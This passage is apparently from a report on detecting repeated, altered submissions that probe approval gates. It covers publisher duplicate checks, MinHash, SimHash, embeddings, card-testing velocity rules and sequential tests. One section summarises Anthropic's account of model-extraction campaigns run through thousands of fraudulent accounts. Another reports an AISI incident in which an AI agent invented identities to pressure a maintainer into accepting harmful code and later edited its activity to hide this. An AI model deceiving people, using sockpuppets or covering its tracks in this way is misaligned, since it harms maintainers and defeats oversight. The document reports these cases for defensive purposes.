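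*Duplicate IP Check*, a staff guide from Rockefeller University Press, describes a simpler rule. The press's software flags a new manuscript if another arrived from the same IP address in the previous two weeks. The managing editor then asks the author for an institutional email address and a link to their laboratory or institution. Once the author supplies the email address, the editor describes the conflict and asks the author to explain it. If the author does not reply within two weeks, the journal withdraws the manuscript.

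Many colleagues at one university may share an internet address, so the rule is bound to catch some honest authors, but they get a chance to explain before the journal does anything final. The short window works for detecting a company that submits many papers at once. It would help little in detecting a prober at the permit office who waits for each answer and so sends a form only every two weeks.

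### The publishers' shared duplicate check

When a submitter moves between institutions, each has only part of the series. Publishers have partly dealt with this through the Integrity Hub, a shared service of the International Association of Scientific, Technical and Medical Publishers (STM). It mainly targets *paper mills*, businesses that produce and sell fraudulent research. Lawson and colleagues recount that the working group behind its duplicate check began in 2021 with six publishers. Sharing unpublished manuscripts raised legal difficulties, and the group wanted a trusted third party to hold the manuscripts.

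STM (2026) reports that the Hub screens 200,000 papers a month and that more than 50 publishers have built it into their editorial work, up from 125,000 papers and more than 35 publishers in STM (2025). The timing of this growth is unclear because the newer document, headed June 2026, still dates its source data to September 2025. These totals cover all the Hub's tools. *A community-driven boost for research integrity* (Cafolla, 2024) reports that the duplicate check covered 35,000 manuscripts a month from 12 publishers in May 2024. About 1% of these, or roughly 350 a month, were also under submission at another participating journal. The check can find a duplicate only if both journals take part, so the true share was probably higher.

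RUP's *Duplicate Submissions*, another of the press's staff guides, explains how the check works:

1. An author submits a manuscript, and the journal's submission system automatically sends its data to the Hub.
2. The Hub compares it with the manuscripts that participating journals are still considering.
3. If two match, the Hub alerts both publishers. The alert shows how closely the abstracts and author lists agree.
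4. RUP puts its manuscript on hold and contacts the other publisher. It shares the author list, and if its own copy was the later one, it asks whether the other journal has already rejected the paper.
5. If both journals are still considering the paper, RUP withdraws it and tells the author why. If the other journal had rejected it before the author sent it to RUP, the editors record a false positive and carry on.
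6. The Hub stores a manuscript's data until the journal sends a signal that it has rejected or accepted the paper, or that the paper has been withdrawn.

The comparison originally used details such as the title and abstract. Cafolla describes a newer version, developed by the publisher Elsevier, that compares the full text with "previous submissions". Most of the evidence suggests that the Hub does not keep manuscripts after a decision, although that phrase could suggest that it does. STM (2023) launched the check to find manuscripts that authors send to several journals "simultaneously", and Knowledgespeak's *Taylor & Francis joins STM's Integrity Hub to detect duplicate journal submissions* says that it shows whether a new manuscript is "also under consideration elsewhere". The strongest evidence is RUP's procedure, which counts papers that another journal has already refused as false positives.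 They would not be false positives if the check were meant to find them.

The check therefore detects simultaneous submissions but misses variants sent one after another. If an author waits for one journal to reject a paper, changes a paragraph and sends the new version to a second journal, the Hub no longer has an active copy of the first version to compare it with. The author could repeat this ten times without triggering an alert, as long as every journal sends its rejection signal.

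This design suits publishing, where taking a rejected paper to another journal is normal and honest, but it would not suit a permit office. It would catch a prober who sends fourteen similar forms at once under different names, but miss one who waits for each answer before sending the next. To catch both, an office has to keep refused forms after the decision. If several offices apply the same ceiling, they would also have to share those records, much as card networks count attempts across many shops.

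STM's *Integrity Hub* mentions privacy and competition law as constraints even on the Hub's present service, and pooled records of refusals would hold far more information about honest people than the Hub does. Keeping the history within one organisation is easier. Silverchair's *Q4.2025 Release* (2025) introduced test versions of tools that search a publisher's own past records, including rejected articles, for groups of authors with unusually close connections.

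### Coordinated accounts at an AI company

The largest numbers come from AI companies, whose customers can send thousands of requests a day. In *model extraction*, somebody copies a machine-learning model by sending it many queries and learning from its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

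This averages around 670 exchanges per account, which many ordinary customers would exceed. Anthropic describes one typical prompt, a request for expert data analysis, that could look harmless on its own. The pattern appeared when variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic linked the accounts in all three campaigns by comparing internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot's accounts were of several types and used different access routes, which made them harder to recognise as one operation, but the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released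 a new model, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Its account also doesn't include data that would let an outsider check the attributions. The claim that the accounts acted together is easier to believe than the claim about who controlled them, because shared payments and synchronised traffic bear directly on whether they were coordinated. Most gates only need to establish coordination. A permit office can recognise that applications under six names are part of one search for the most it will approve, without finding out who is behind them.

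One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Grouping accounts by the reseller's network alone would have falsely linked those customers to the copying.

The campaigns mostly collected answers to train on rather than looking for a decision boundary, but one part came close to that. According to Anthropic, the DeepSeek campaign included tasks in which Claude graded work against set criteria, producing scores for training another model. If a gate uses a language model as its reviewer, somebody could build a private copy of the reviewer this way, and the operator would have to detect the copying itself. A permit office also has far less evidence than Anthropic had, because thousands of requests reveal patterns of timing and repetition that can't be seen in eight forms.

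### An AI agent with invented identities

A person who wants six convincing identities has to invent and maintain them. In July 2026 an AI agent created several fake identities without being told to, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. During a computer-security exercise set by AISI, the agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, which is software that outsiders can help to write. It used the identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides on proposed changes, to approve the code. The maintainer refused.

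AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, nearly all by one model, and says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The incident shows that an agent can do this, but it doesn't show that gates should expect it often.

The invented people supported a single submission instead of submitting rival versions of the code, so an operator who links only submitters would have missed them. Reviews, references and comments need the same records as submissions. ScholarOne's check covers reviews, partly because an author may pose as their own reviewer.

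When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so a gate should store each submission as it first arrived. AISI also found that later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Even a perfect match on the account would therefore not have shown that one agent was responsible.

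## Recognising a submission as a variant of an earlier one

An office that keeps every form as it first arrived can search the collection for altered copies, including those submitted under names that nobody has linked to each other. Search engines have done this with web pages since the 1990s. The main choice is how much alteration to allow for, because methods that find heavily altered copies also match unrelated documents.

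### Identical files

A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file. The same file always produces the same code. With cryptographic hashes such as SHA-1, changing a single byte produces a completely different code, so an office can find identical files by comparing codes. It would find no matches among the six forms used to search for the income ceiling, because each form declared a different income.

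*Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives an idea of how much exact matching misses. Among 13,197 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, exact matching identified 5.81% as duplicates, while a method based on overlapping phrases identified 31.32%.

Exact hashes are still useful for attachments. Somebody who changes one figure on a form has no reason to alter the land survey that goes with it, so the same survey file under six names is a strong match even if the rest of the text is new. (A fresh scan of the same page would need an image hash, which gives similar pictures similar codes.)

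### Overlapping phrases

To find copies that are close but not identical, a program can break each text into overlapping runs of words, known as *shingles*. Take two sentences from different versions of one application:

- My household lives on 32,500 a year from part-time work.
- My household lives on 31,000 a year from part-time work.

Each sentence has ten words and therefore eight three-word shingles, starting with "my household lives". Three of the eight contain the income, which differs between the sentences, so the sentences share the other five. The *Jaccard similarity* of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both. Here that is 5 / (5 + 3 + 3), or about 0.45.

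The similarity depends heavily on the length of the shingles. With single words, the same two sentences share nine of eleven shingles, for a similarity of 0.82. It also depends on the length of the text. In a 500-word statement with one changed figure, 495 of 501 three-word shingles appear in both versions, so the similarity is 0.99.

Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* defines a second measure, *containment*, for a text placed inside a longer one. It is the share of the shorter text's shingles that also occur in the longer one. If an applicant pastes an old 500-word statement into a new one of 1,500 words, the Jaccard similarity is only about 0.33, but the containment of the old statement in the new one is 1.

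### MinHash

Full sets of shingles take up a lot of space, and comparing them is slow. Broder's solution was to keep a small sample from each document, chosen so that the samples alone show how similar the documents are. The method, MinHash, has several versions. The one in the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* works like this:

1. List the document's shingles.
2. Turn each shingle into a number with a hash function. The numbers look random, but the same shingle always gets the same number.
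3. Keep the smallest number and discard the rest.
4. Do the same with 99 other hash functions. The 100 smallest numbers make up the document's *signature*.
5. Compare two documents by counting the positions at which their signatures agree. If 45 of the 100 agree, the estimated similarity is 0.45.

The two sentences above show why this works. Between them they have eleven different shingles, five of which they share, and each of the eleven is equally likely to receive the smallest number. If a shared shingle receives it, both sentences keep that number and the signatures agree. If one of the other six does, only one sentence contains it, so the signatures differ. The chance of agreement is therefore 5/11, which is the Jaccard similarity. With 100 hash functions, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05.

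Broder considered 100 samples reasonable for practical purposes and 200 more than enough, or 300 to 800 bytes per document. Comparison needs only the signatures, so an office that deletes the text of old forms could keep their signatures and still match new forms against them. However, it could no longer see what had changed, which matters more than the similarity score.

### Comparing only the likely pairs

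The permit office's 20,000 resubmitters send at least 40,000 forms a year, which make about 800 million pairs. If a computer needs a microsecond to compare two signatures, as *Finding Similar Items* assumes, the office can compare every pair in 13 minutes. A publisher with 4.6 million manuscripts has more than 10 trillion pairs and would need four months.

*Banding* avoids most of that work. The program cuts each signature of 100 numbers into 20 bands of five, and two documents become a candidate pair if all five numbers agree in at least one band. It can find such pairs by sorting documents with the same five numbers into the same group, without looking at any other pairs. For two documents with similarity s:

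- all five numbers in one band agree with probability s^5
- at least one of the five differs with probability 1 − s^5
- this happens in all 20 bands with probability (1 − s^5)^20
- the documents become a candidate pair with probability 1 − (1 − s^5)^20

This is 4.7% at a similarity of 0.3, 47% at 0.5 and 99.96% at 0.8. The program then compares the candidates' full signatures and drops any pair below the chosen cut-off.

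The number and length of the bands determine where the curve rises. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes how to clean text for training language models, uses 14 bands of eight. By the same formula, that catches about 92% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 but 5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5. Missing a few duplicates does little harm when cleaning training text, but a gate that misses one resubmission has a gap in its record of the series. A gate should therefore use shorter bands and accept more wasted comparisons.

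Broder points out that consecutive versions of a paper may be roughly the same while version 100 is far from version 1. An office should therefore compare each new form with every earlier version, because comparing it only with the original would miss the connection after a few rounds of changes.

### SimHash

SimHash, which the computer scientist Moses Charikar devised, reduces a whole document to a single code. *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) describes a 64-bit version. The program starts with 64 counters at zero and hashes each word to a string of 64 ones and zeros. It adds the word's weight to the counters where the string has a one and subtracts it where the string has a zero. After the last word, it writes a one for each positive counter and a zero for each of the rest.

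Changing one word in 500 moves the counters only slightly, so few of them change sign and the new code differs from the old in only a few bits. On a collection of 8 billion web pages, Manku and colleagues treated two pages as near-duplicates if their codes differed in at most three bits. Precision (here, the share of reported pairs that were correct) and *recall* (the share of all correct pairs that were reported) were both near 0.75.

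Evidence is mixed on whether SimHash or MinHash is better. In *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, Henzinger (2006) ran SimHash and a shingle method built on MinHash on 1.6 billion pages and had a person judge a sample of the matches. SimHash reached a precision of 0.50, compared with 0.38 for the shingle method. Combining the two raised precision to 0.79 but found about a fifth fewer correct pairs than the shingle method alone. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) cites work in which MinHash generally did better, and lists savings in storage and computing time as SimHash's main advantage.

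MinHash is probably a better choice than SimHash for most gates. It takes word order into account, which SimHash ignores if it works from single words, and its score is easier to explain to an applicant who asks why the office thinks two forms are related. Storage is hardly a concern for a permit office, because 40,000 MinHash signatures of 400 bytes each fit into 16 megabytes.

### Reworded text

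Neither method works well on thoroughly reworded submissions. "We get by on part-time earnings of 32,500 annually" shares no three-word sequence with the first sentence above, so their similarity is zero, although the facts are the same. A language model can reword an entire application this way in seconds.

*HaloMark* (2026), a paper on proving where text data comes from, measured how editing affects similarity in 200 short web passages, comparing runs of five characters instead of words. The average similarity to the original was 0.863 after light edits, which replaced up to about 10% of the text, and 0.301 after paraphrasing. At a similarity of 0.301, the 20 bands described above would pick up only about one pair in 20.

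*Sentence embeddings* can find many of these copies. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a model computes from a text. The model is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A program treats two lists as vectors and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

Embeddings can confuse a rewrite with an independent text on the same subject, because both have similar meanings. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) compared news articles rewritten by a language model with independent reports of the same events. Across the embedding models tested, the median cosine similarity was between 0.89 and 0.98 for rewrites and between 0.84 and 0.94 for independent reports. With the cut-off set to allow 5% false alarms, the embeddings detected between 46% and 75% of the rewrites, while the paper's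 proposed detector detected 91%. For rewrites adapted to evade detection, the rates were 42% to 63% for the embeddings and 68% for the proposed detector.

These figures may overstate how well the embeddings work, because the false-alarm rate was measured on a comparison set that a program assembled. The paper confirmed only 11 reports as independent, and every embedding model was worse at telling those apart from the rewrites. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be high at a gate. A thousand applications to convert a garage form about 500,000 pairs, so 5% would mean about 25,000 false matches between unrelated applicants.

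The plagiarism contest at PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, produced similar difficulties. According to *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025), all the entries compared embeddings to find passages that language models had paraphrased. Most scored below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, and they found the least when the paraphrasing model had been given complex instructions. The test also contained passages that a model had altered without plagiarising anything, and some entries reported more of these than real plagiarism. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the 2025 task lacked realism and announces a new one, in which the plagiarised text merges several sources or splits one source into several passages.

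### A conference that checked for reworded papers

Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues (2026) give the most useful account of such a search in practice in *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions*. They describe how the organisers of AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, looked for papers that authors had sent to two places at once. Simultaneous submission differs from probing, but the matching task is the same. They report that exact duplicates are now less common than papers that describe the same work in different words.

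The organisers had 22,423 manuscripts under review and compared them with each other and with submissions to nine other venues. They worked in three stages:

1. An embedding model scored the similarity of titles and abstracts for pairs of papers with at least one author in common. Pairs that scored 0.9 or more went on to the next stage.
2. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, compared the full texts and rated their overlap from 0 to 5.
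3. Three people read each pair that had received a 5, and some that had received a 4. The conference rejected a paper only if all three agreed.

Between venues, 98,846 pairs shared an author, and 11,475 of those reached 0.9. GPT-5 compared 4,412 pairs and gave 49 of them a score of 5, of which the readers upheld 39 (80%). Within the conference, they upheld only 12 of the 21 pairs they read (57%). Even after two rounds of filtering, a fair number of the remaining matches were wrong, and some papers with similar abstracts were separate pieces of work.

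The search also missed papers. Readers rejected some pairs that GPT-5 had scored only 2, and Wagstaff and colleagues suspect the search had rather low recall. In total the conference rejected 141 papers, including exact duplicates, but the organisers believe the true number of violations was far higher.

In one of their side tests, GPT-5 compared 18,250 pairs of similar papers with no author in common. It gave four pairs a 5, and the readers rejected all three that they checked. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an office should compare texts even when it hasn't linked their submitters. Otherwise, a prober using six invented names would never come up for comparison.

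Many of the reworded papers also reported the same results, sometimes identical to the last decimal, under a new name for the algorithm. Authors who reword a paper tend to leave the numbers unchanged, so a program that extracts numbers, dates and names can find copies that no longer share any phrases.

### Comparing forms field by field

A form already separates figures from prose, so an office can compare each field by a suitable method: amounts by the difference between them, dates by the number of days apart, free text by MinHash, and attachments by exact hash. It should first put entries into a standard format so that "32,500" and "32500.00" count as equal.

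Researchers have long found duplicate publications by comparing bibliographic fields. *On the prevalence and scientific impact of duplicate publications* (2009) counted two papers in different journals as duplicates if they had the same title, the same first author and the same number of references. This rule rarely matches unrelated papers, but an author can defeat it by changing one word of the title. A gate therefore needs a rule that still works when a few fields differ.

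The fields differ in importance as well. A changed telephone number tells an applicant nothing about the income ceiling, so a form that differs only there should not count as a new attempt to find it. The office can give each field a weight for its influence on the decision and add up the weights of the fields that changed. With invented weights, the second forms from the two applicants introduced at the start would compare with their first forms as follows:

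| Field | Weight | Applicant who lacked a survey | Applicant who varied the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared income | 5 | No change | 40,000 to 20,000 |
| Land survey | 5 | Missing to attached | No change |
| Household size | 2 | No change | No change |
| Telephone number | 0 | One digit corrected | No change |
| Total weight of changes | | 5 | 5 |

The totals are equal, although one applicant was fixing a fault and the other was exploring. A program that stored only the total, or only a text similarity of 0.99, would lose this distinction. The record should therefore include which field changed, its old and new values, and what the office decided in between. For the six-form search, that gives five changes to a single field: −20,000, +10,000, +5,000, −2,500 and −1,500.

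### Near-duplicates among Elsevier's manuscripts

The publisher Elsevier has shown that matching on this scale is practical. In *How near-duplicate detection improves editors' and authors' publishing experience*, Kashnitsky, Kandala and colleagues (2021) collected 4.6 million manuscripts submitted to more than 2,000 Elsevier journals between January 2018 and October 2020. They ran MinHash with banding on titles and abstracts and counted a pair as near-duplicates if the Jaccard similarity exceeded 0.8.

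A quarter of the manuscripts had a near-duplicate submitted earlier. In over 90% of pairs with near-duplicate titles, one manuscript was a resubmission after a journal had rejected the other. Only 2.5% of manuscripts were under consideration at more than one journal at once, the misconduct Elsevier wanted to catch. An editor who treated every match as suspicious would have alleged misconduct in more than a million manuscripts, most of which were normal resubmissions after a rejection.

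Elsevier keeps rejected manuscripts, so its system can follow a paper from one journal to the next, which the publishers' shared duplicate check apparently can't do. Kashnitsky and colleagues call this path a "manuscript journey" and propose using it to help authors. Elsevier offers to transfer rejected papers to other journals, and the researchers estimated that using the journey could improve 1% of transfers by avoiding journals that had already processed the paper. A gate could use the same history to look for probing.

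The paper gives no error rates and acknowledges that the method cannot catch paraphrasing. Its data end in 2020, so it also can't show how many authors now reword a paper with a language model before resubmitting it. On Kashnitsky's recommendation, a later study at another publisher, SAGE, used the method to look for duplicated text in referees' reports (*Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud*, 2022).

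### Common errors

Shared templates cause most of the false matches. Suppose a form has 450 words of printed text and 50 words of answers. Two strangers who give completely different answers still reach a Jaccard similarity of 0.82, which is above Elsevier's cut-off. In Henzinger's test, the shingle method had a precision of 0.86 for pages from different websites but only 0.34 for pages from the same site, where standard text surrounded a different main item. Pages from a single genetics database appeared in 19% of the pairs in her larger sample. These pages were 200 to 400 words long and differed in 10 to 30 words, and the human judge rejected every such pair that was checked.

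An office knows its own template and can delete it before comparing submissions. Law firms and AI assistants also add standard wording, which the office can handle by ignoring any phrase that appears in more than, say, 1% of all forms. Methods sections in scientific papers pose a similar problem, because a laboratory that repeats a procedure has good reason to describe it in the same words. Elsevier's system avoids this by comparing only titles and abstracts.

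Translation can make a variant look unrelated to the original. A form in Polish and its English version share almost no phrases, so MinHash gives them a similarity near zero. The office can translate everything into one language first or use an embedding model that covers both. Numbers and addresses mostly survive translation, so comparing the forms field by field may be enough.

A change to a single number is harder to notice because every score stays high. Embeddings don't solve this. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on financial text and found that they generally struggled to capture numerical details, such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. A high score is correct here, since the second form is a variant of the first. The danger comes from software that removes duplicates. The procedure in *Mix, MinHash,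 and Match* keeps one document from each group and deletes the rest, which is sensible for training data but at the permit office would delete five of the six forms in the income search.

### Choosing a cut-off

A cut-off from another institution is of little use. Elsevier's 0.8 and AAAI's 0.9 are cut-offs on different measures, and AAAI's scores weren't comparable between venues because the software rescaled each batch separately. An office has to set its own cut-off using pairs of submissions that people have judged.

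Manku and colleagues sampled an equal number of pairs at each distance from 1 to 10 bits, labelled each pair as correct, incorrect or impossible to judge, and plotted precision and recall for each possible cut-off. A permit office could do much the same. Suppose that it removes the template, sorts its pairs of forms by similarity, and has two officials label 100 pairs from each range without seeing the scores. All the figures here are invented:

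| Similarity | Pairs in the range | Variants among 100 labelled | Estimated variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 12,000 | 95 | 11,400 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 10,000 | 70 | 7,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40,000 | 5 | 2,000 |

The last column multiplies the share of variants by the number of pairs in the range. Without this step, a cut-off of 0.5 would seem to have a precision of 57% (170 of the 300 labelled pairs), when it is about 33% (20,400 of 62,000). A cut-off of 0.9 has a precision of 95% but finds only 56% of the 20,400 estimated variants. A cut-off of 0.7 has a precision of 84% and finds 90% of them.

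The office would probably choose 0.7, or lower if a second check can remove the extra pairs with little effort. A wrong match at this stage wastes a minute or two of a clerk's time, provided nobody acts on it alone, whereas a missed form leaves the series incomplete.

Those recall figures are too optimistic, because they leave out every variant below 0.5. If 400,000 pairs lie between 0.3 and 0.5, and officials check 100 of them and find no variants, the true share could still be as high as 3%, or 12,000 pairs. Henzinger didn't measure recall, since nobody could have found every near-duplicate among 1.6 billion pages by hand. An office can partly measure recall by having a language model reword a few hundred old forms, adding the results to a test copy of the archive and counting how many its system finds. It should repeat the test when it changes the form or when applicants start using a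 new AI assistant.

The officials also need a clear question to answer about each pair. AAAI's instructions to GPT-5 asked whether two papers were "malicious attempts by the authors to thwart dual submission policies", but it is rarely possible to judge motive from two texts. Several authors turned out to be confused about the rules or surprised that they had broken them. When judging pairs to set a cut-off, the officials should decide only whether somebody produced one form by altering the other. By that test, the applicant who came back with a land survey also sent a variant, and a system that fails to match those two forms has made an error.

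## Counting attempts and refusals, as card networks and spam filters do

Once an office has matched a submitter's variants, the simplest thing it can do is count them. Card networks and computer security teams do this on a large scale. Their rules are easy to run and explain, but they come from settings where hardly anybody has an honest reason to keep trying.

### Card testing

When somebody pays online, the shop asks the bank that issued the card to approve the payment. The bank's answer to this request, called an *authorisation*, shows whether the card details work. In *card testing*, fraudsters use these answers to find working cards. Visa (2021) distinguishes two kinds in its guidance to banks and payment companies. In an *enumeration attack*, fraudsters try combinations of card number, expiry date, security code and postcode until the issuing bank approves one. In *account testing*,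 they make one or two small payments with stolen details to check that the account is active. Visa (2024) puts fraud losses from enumeration at $1.1 billion a year.

An enumeration attack fits the definition of a probing campaign, but it searches inefficiently. A fraudster whose security code is declined rules out only that code, whereas an applicant whose income of 35,000 is refused by the permit office learns that every higher income would fail too. Finding one value among 1,000 takes about 500 guesses on average when each guess rules out only itself, but ten when each guess halves the range. Card testers therefore have to send many requests, which is why counting works so well against them.

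### Velocity rules

A *velocity rule* limits how many attempts or refusals may share one key, such as a card, account or device, within a set time. Whoever writes the rule has to choose what to count, which key to count it under, how long the period is and how high the limit should be. Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023) gives the example of five authorisations from one IP address or card number, and leaves the period to the merchant. Between them, Visa's two guides recommend watching several combinations:

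| What to count | Key | What a high count may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Payment attempts | IP address, device or email address | One person is trying many cards |
| Cards added | Customer account or session | The same |
| New customer accounts | IP address | Somebody is getting around the limits on each account |
| Declines for a wrong code, an expired card or an invalid number | Merchant | Somebody is guessing |
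| Approved payments that the merchant never collects | Merchant | Somebody wanted the answer and not the goods |

The list of declines covers reasons that suggest guessing and leaves out lack of funds, which is common among honest customers. A permit office could likewise count refusals over income separately from refusals over a missing survey. That would spare many honest applicants, although some honest people get their income wrong more than once.

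This kind of counting depends on knowing the reason for each refusal. Visa notes that the merchant's bank may receive only a general "do not honor" code instead of the original. A vague answer gives the fraudster less information, but it also removes information the merchant's side could use to detect the attack. An office that gives applicants only brief reasons should still record the full reasons internally.

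An office can also count approved permits that nobody takes up, which are the equivalent of uncollected payments. The applicant who tried six incomes received three approvals but needed only one. Counting unused permits would reveal the extra approvals, which a count of refusals would miss.

Visa also reports that fraudsters have moved some of their testing to *authentication*, the step where a bank checks the customer's identity before authorising the payment. A rule that counts only authorisations would miss those attempts. A permit office could miss attempts in the same way if it counts formal applications but not questions to its helpline or online eligibility checker.

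The time window is the weakest part of a velocity rule. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that anyone who knows the window can avoid detection by spacing out the attempts. Applicants at the permit office can do this without planning to, because a limit of five forms a month would never catch someone who waits two weeks for each answer. Counting over six months would catch that applicant, but it would also add up the refusals of honest people who had a difficult six months.

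### Visa's threshold for merchants

Visa also counts card testing at the level of the merchant. Under its Acquirer Monitoring Program, Visa requires *acquirers*, the banks that handle payments for merchants, to take steps to keep each merchant below a monthly limit. A merchant exceeds the limit if both of these are true:

- Visa identifies at least 300,000 of the merchant's authorisations as enumerated, counting approvals and declines.
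- These make up at least 20% of all the merchant's authorisations, again counting both.

A shop exceeds the limit only if its enumerated authorisations are above both the minimum count and 20% of its total. A shop with 250,000 enumerated authorisations out of 1 million is over 20% but below the minimum count. One with 400,000 out of 5 million is above the minimum count but at only 8%. One with 350,000 out of 1.4 million exceeds the limit, because it is above the minimum count and at 25%.

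Visa's rule on enumerated transactions appears to be unchanged as of October 2026. *What is the threshold for enumerated transactions under Visa's Acquirer Monitoring Program*, a help page from the payment processor Checkout.com, still gave the figures of 300,000 and 20% in July. Neither PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release*, a list of changes by the card networks, nor Visa's digest of merchant news mentions a change to these figures. On 1 April 2026, Visa lowered a different threshold, for a merchant's ratio of fraud and disputes, from 2.2% to 1.5% in most regions.

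Visa uses its threshold of 300,000 enumerated transactions to find merchants with poor defences, not to detect individual card testers. A machine-learning system, which Visa describes only in outline, first identifies the transactions to be counted. The permit office receives only about 40,000 resubmitters' forms a year, so it can't use the number itself, but the combination of a minimum count and a minimum share is more useful. The minimum count keeps a small merchant from exceeding the limit because of one afternoon of testing, and the minimum share keeps a very large merchant from exceeding it because of the testing it will always attract. A ministry with fifty permit offices could use a similar rule to find the offices that probers favour.

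### What the merchant, the issuer and the network can see

A merchant sees every attempt on its own site, along with the IP address, device and email address, but not what the same person does at other shops. The issuing bank sees attempts on its own cards wherever they occur and knows which card numbers it has never issued, but it can't see attempts on other banks' cards. Visa's network carries requests between merchants and issuing banks, and Visa says it monitors all its clients for account testing.

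What each party can count depends on how somebody spreads the attempts. With 100 attempts in total, divided evenly:

| How the attempts are spread | Each shop counts | Each issuer counts | The network counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card at 20 shops | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 cards from 20 banks at one shop | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| 100 cards from 20 banks at 20 shops | 5 | 5 | 100 |

In the last row, no shop or bank has a count that looks unusual. In *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017) examined the payment sites of 400 leading online merchants. They found that differences between the sites made it practical to spread guesses across many of them, which is a good argument for counting centrally.

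The network's total is useful only if the network can link the 100 attempts to each other. Visa asks merchants to send it the IP addresses, customer names, billing addresses, email addresses and browser details behind suspected tests, and uses the names and addresses to group activity across several clients. This suggests that Visa doesn't always have those details. Central counting depends on linking accounts just as much as local counting does.

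Permit offices that apply the same income ceiling are in the position of the 20 shops, but with no network above them.

### A test that also counts approvals

A count of refusals leaves out how often the same submitter succeeds. If the limit covers a long enough period, a law firm with hundreds of clients will exceed it through volume alone. Jung and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in detecting *port scans*, in which somebody tries many addresses on a computer network to find machines that respond. Most of a scanner's attempts fail because scanners mostly guess, while most legitimate attempts succeed because the visitor usually knows which machine they want.

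The method is a *sequential test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After every attempt, the test updates a score that compares two explanations for the results so far, and it stops as soon as the score passes an upper or lower limit. It suits short series because it does not need a fixed number of attempts.

For example, suppose the permit office refuses 80% of a prober's forms and 40% of an honest resubmitter's.

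1. The score starts at 1, which favours neither explanation.
2. A refusal multiplies it by 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, because refusals are twice as common for probers.
3. An approval multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3, because approvals are three times as common for honest resubmitters.
4. The office chooses its error rates. Here it accepts flagging 1% of honest resubmitters and missing 10% of probers.
5. The upper limit is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, or 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. A score of 90 or more raises the alarm.
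6. The lower limit is the miss rate divided by the share of honest resubmitters that the test doesn't flag, or 0.1 / 0.99 = 0.10. At that score or below, the test clears the submitter.

Six refusals in a row give a score of 64 and seven give 128, so seven straight refusals raise the alarm. Two approvals in a row give 0.11 and three give 0.04, so three straight approvals clear the submitter. In a mixed series, each approval cancels more than one refusal. Most honest applicants would never reach either limit, because they stop after the first approval.

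Jung and colleagues tested their version on a day's records from each of two research laboratories. At the larger one, it compared as follows with two programs that used simple counts:

| Method | Scanners found | Correct flags | Average addresses tried before the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 96% | 96% | 4.1 |
| Bro, set to flag 20 different addresses | 15% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort, set to flag 5 addresses within 60 seconds | 13% | 62% | 14.1 |

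The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers didn't know for certain which visitors were scanners. They labelled many of them by the share of their attempts that failed, which the sequential test also measures, and they admit that this argument is "nearly circular". The scanners that Bro had already identified at the larger laboratory are better evidence. The sequential test also found all of these, after an average of four addresses instead of about 21.

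The test also flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently harmless visitors that had tried at least four addresses. Of these 33, 29 were web crawlers, which index sites for search engines, or proxies, which pass on requests for many users. At other gates, a law firm or an AI assistant that files forms for many applicants resembles a proxy. Jung and colleagues suggest requiring stronger evidence before blocking such visitors, or using a block that expires.

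### Why the test works less well at a permit office

The test was quick for port scans because scanners fail far more often than legitimate visitors. Jung and colleagues assumed failure rates of 80% and 20%, so each failure quadruples the score, and four in a row are enough to flag a scanner, even with a miss rate of only 1%. At the permit office, each refusal only doubles the score, and a prober would need to send about 13 forms on average before the test ended. A search for the ceiling takes eight forms, and the test can raise the alarm in that time only if the office refuses the first seven. The chance of that is 21% for a prober whom the office refuses 80% of the time.

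A more serious flaw is that the test responds to failure, whatever its cause. An honest applicant with a weak case, whose forms the office also refuses 80% of the time, produces the same scores as the prober. If the two send equally many forms, the test is as likely to flag one as the other. The false-alarm rate of 1% applies only to honest people who match the assumed refusal rate of 40%. With the limits above, the chances for other submitters are:

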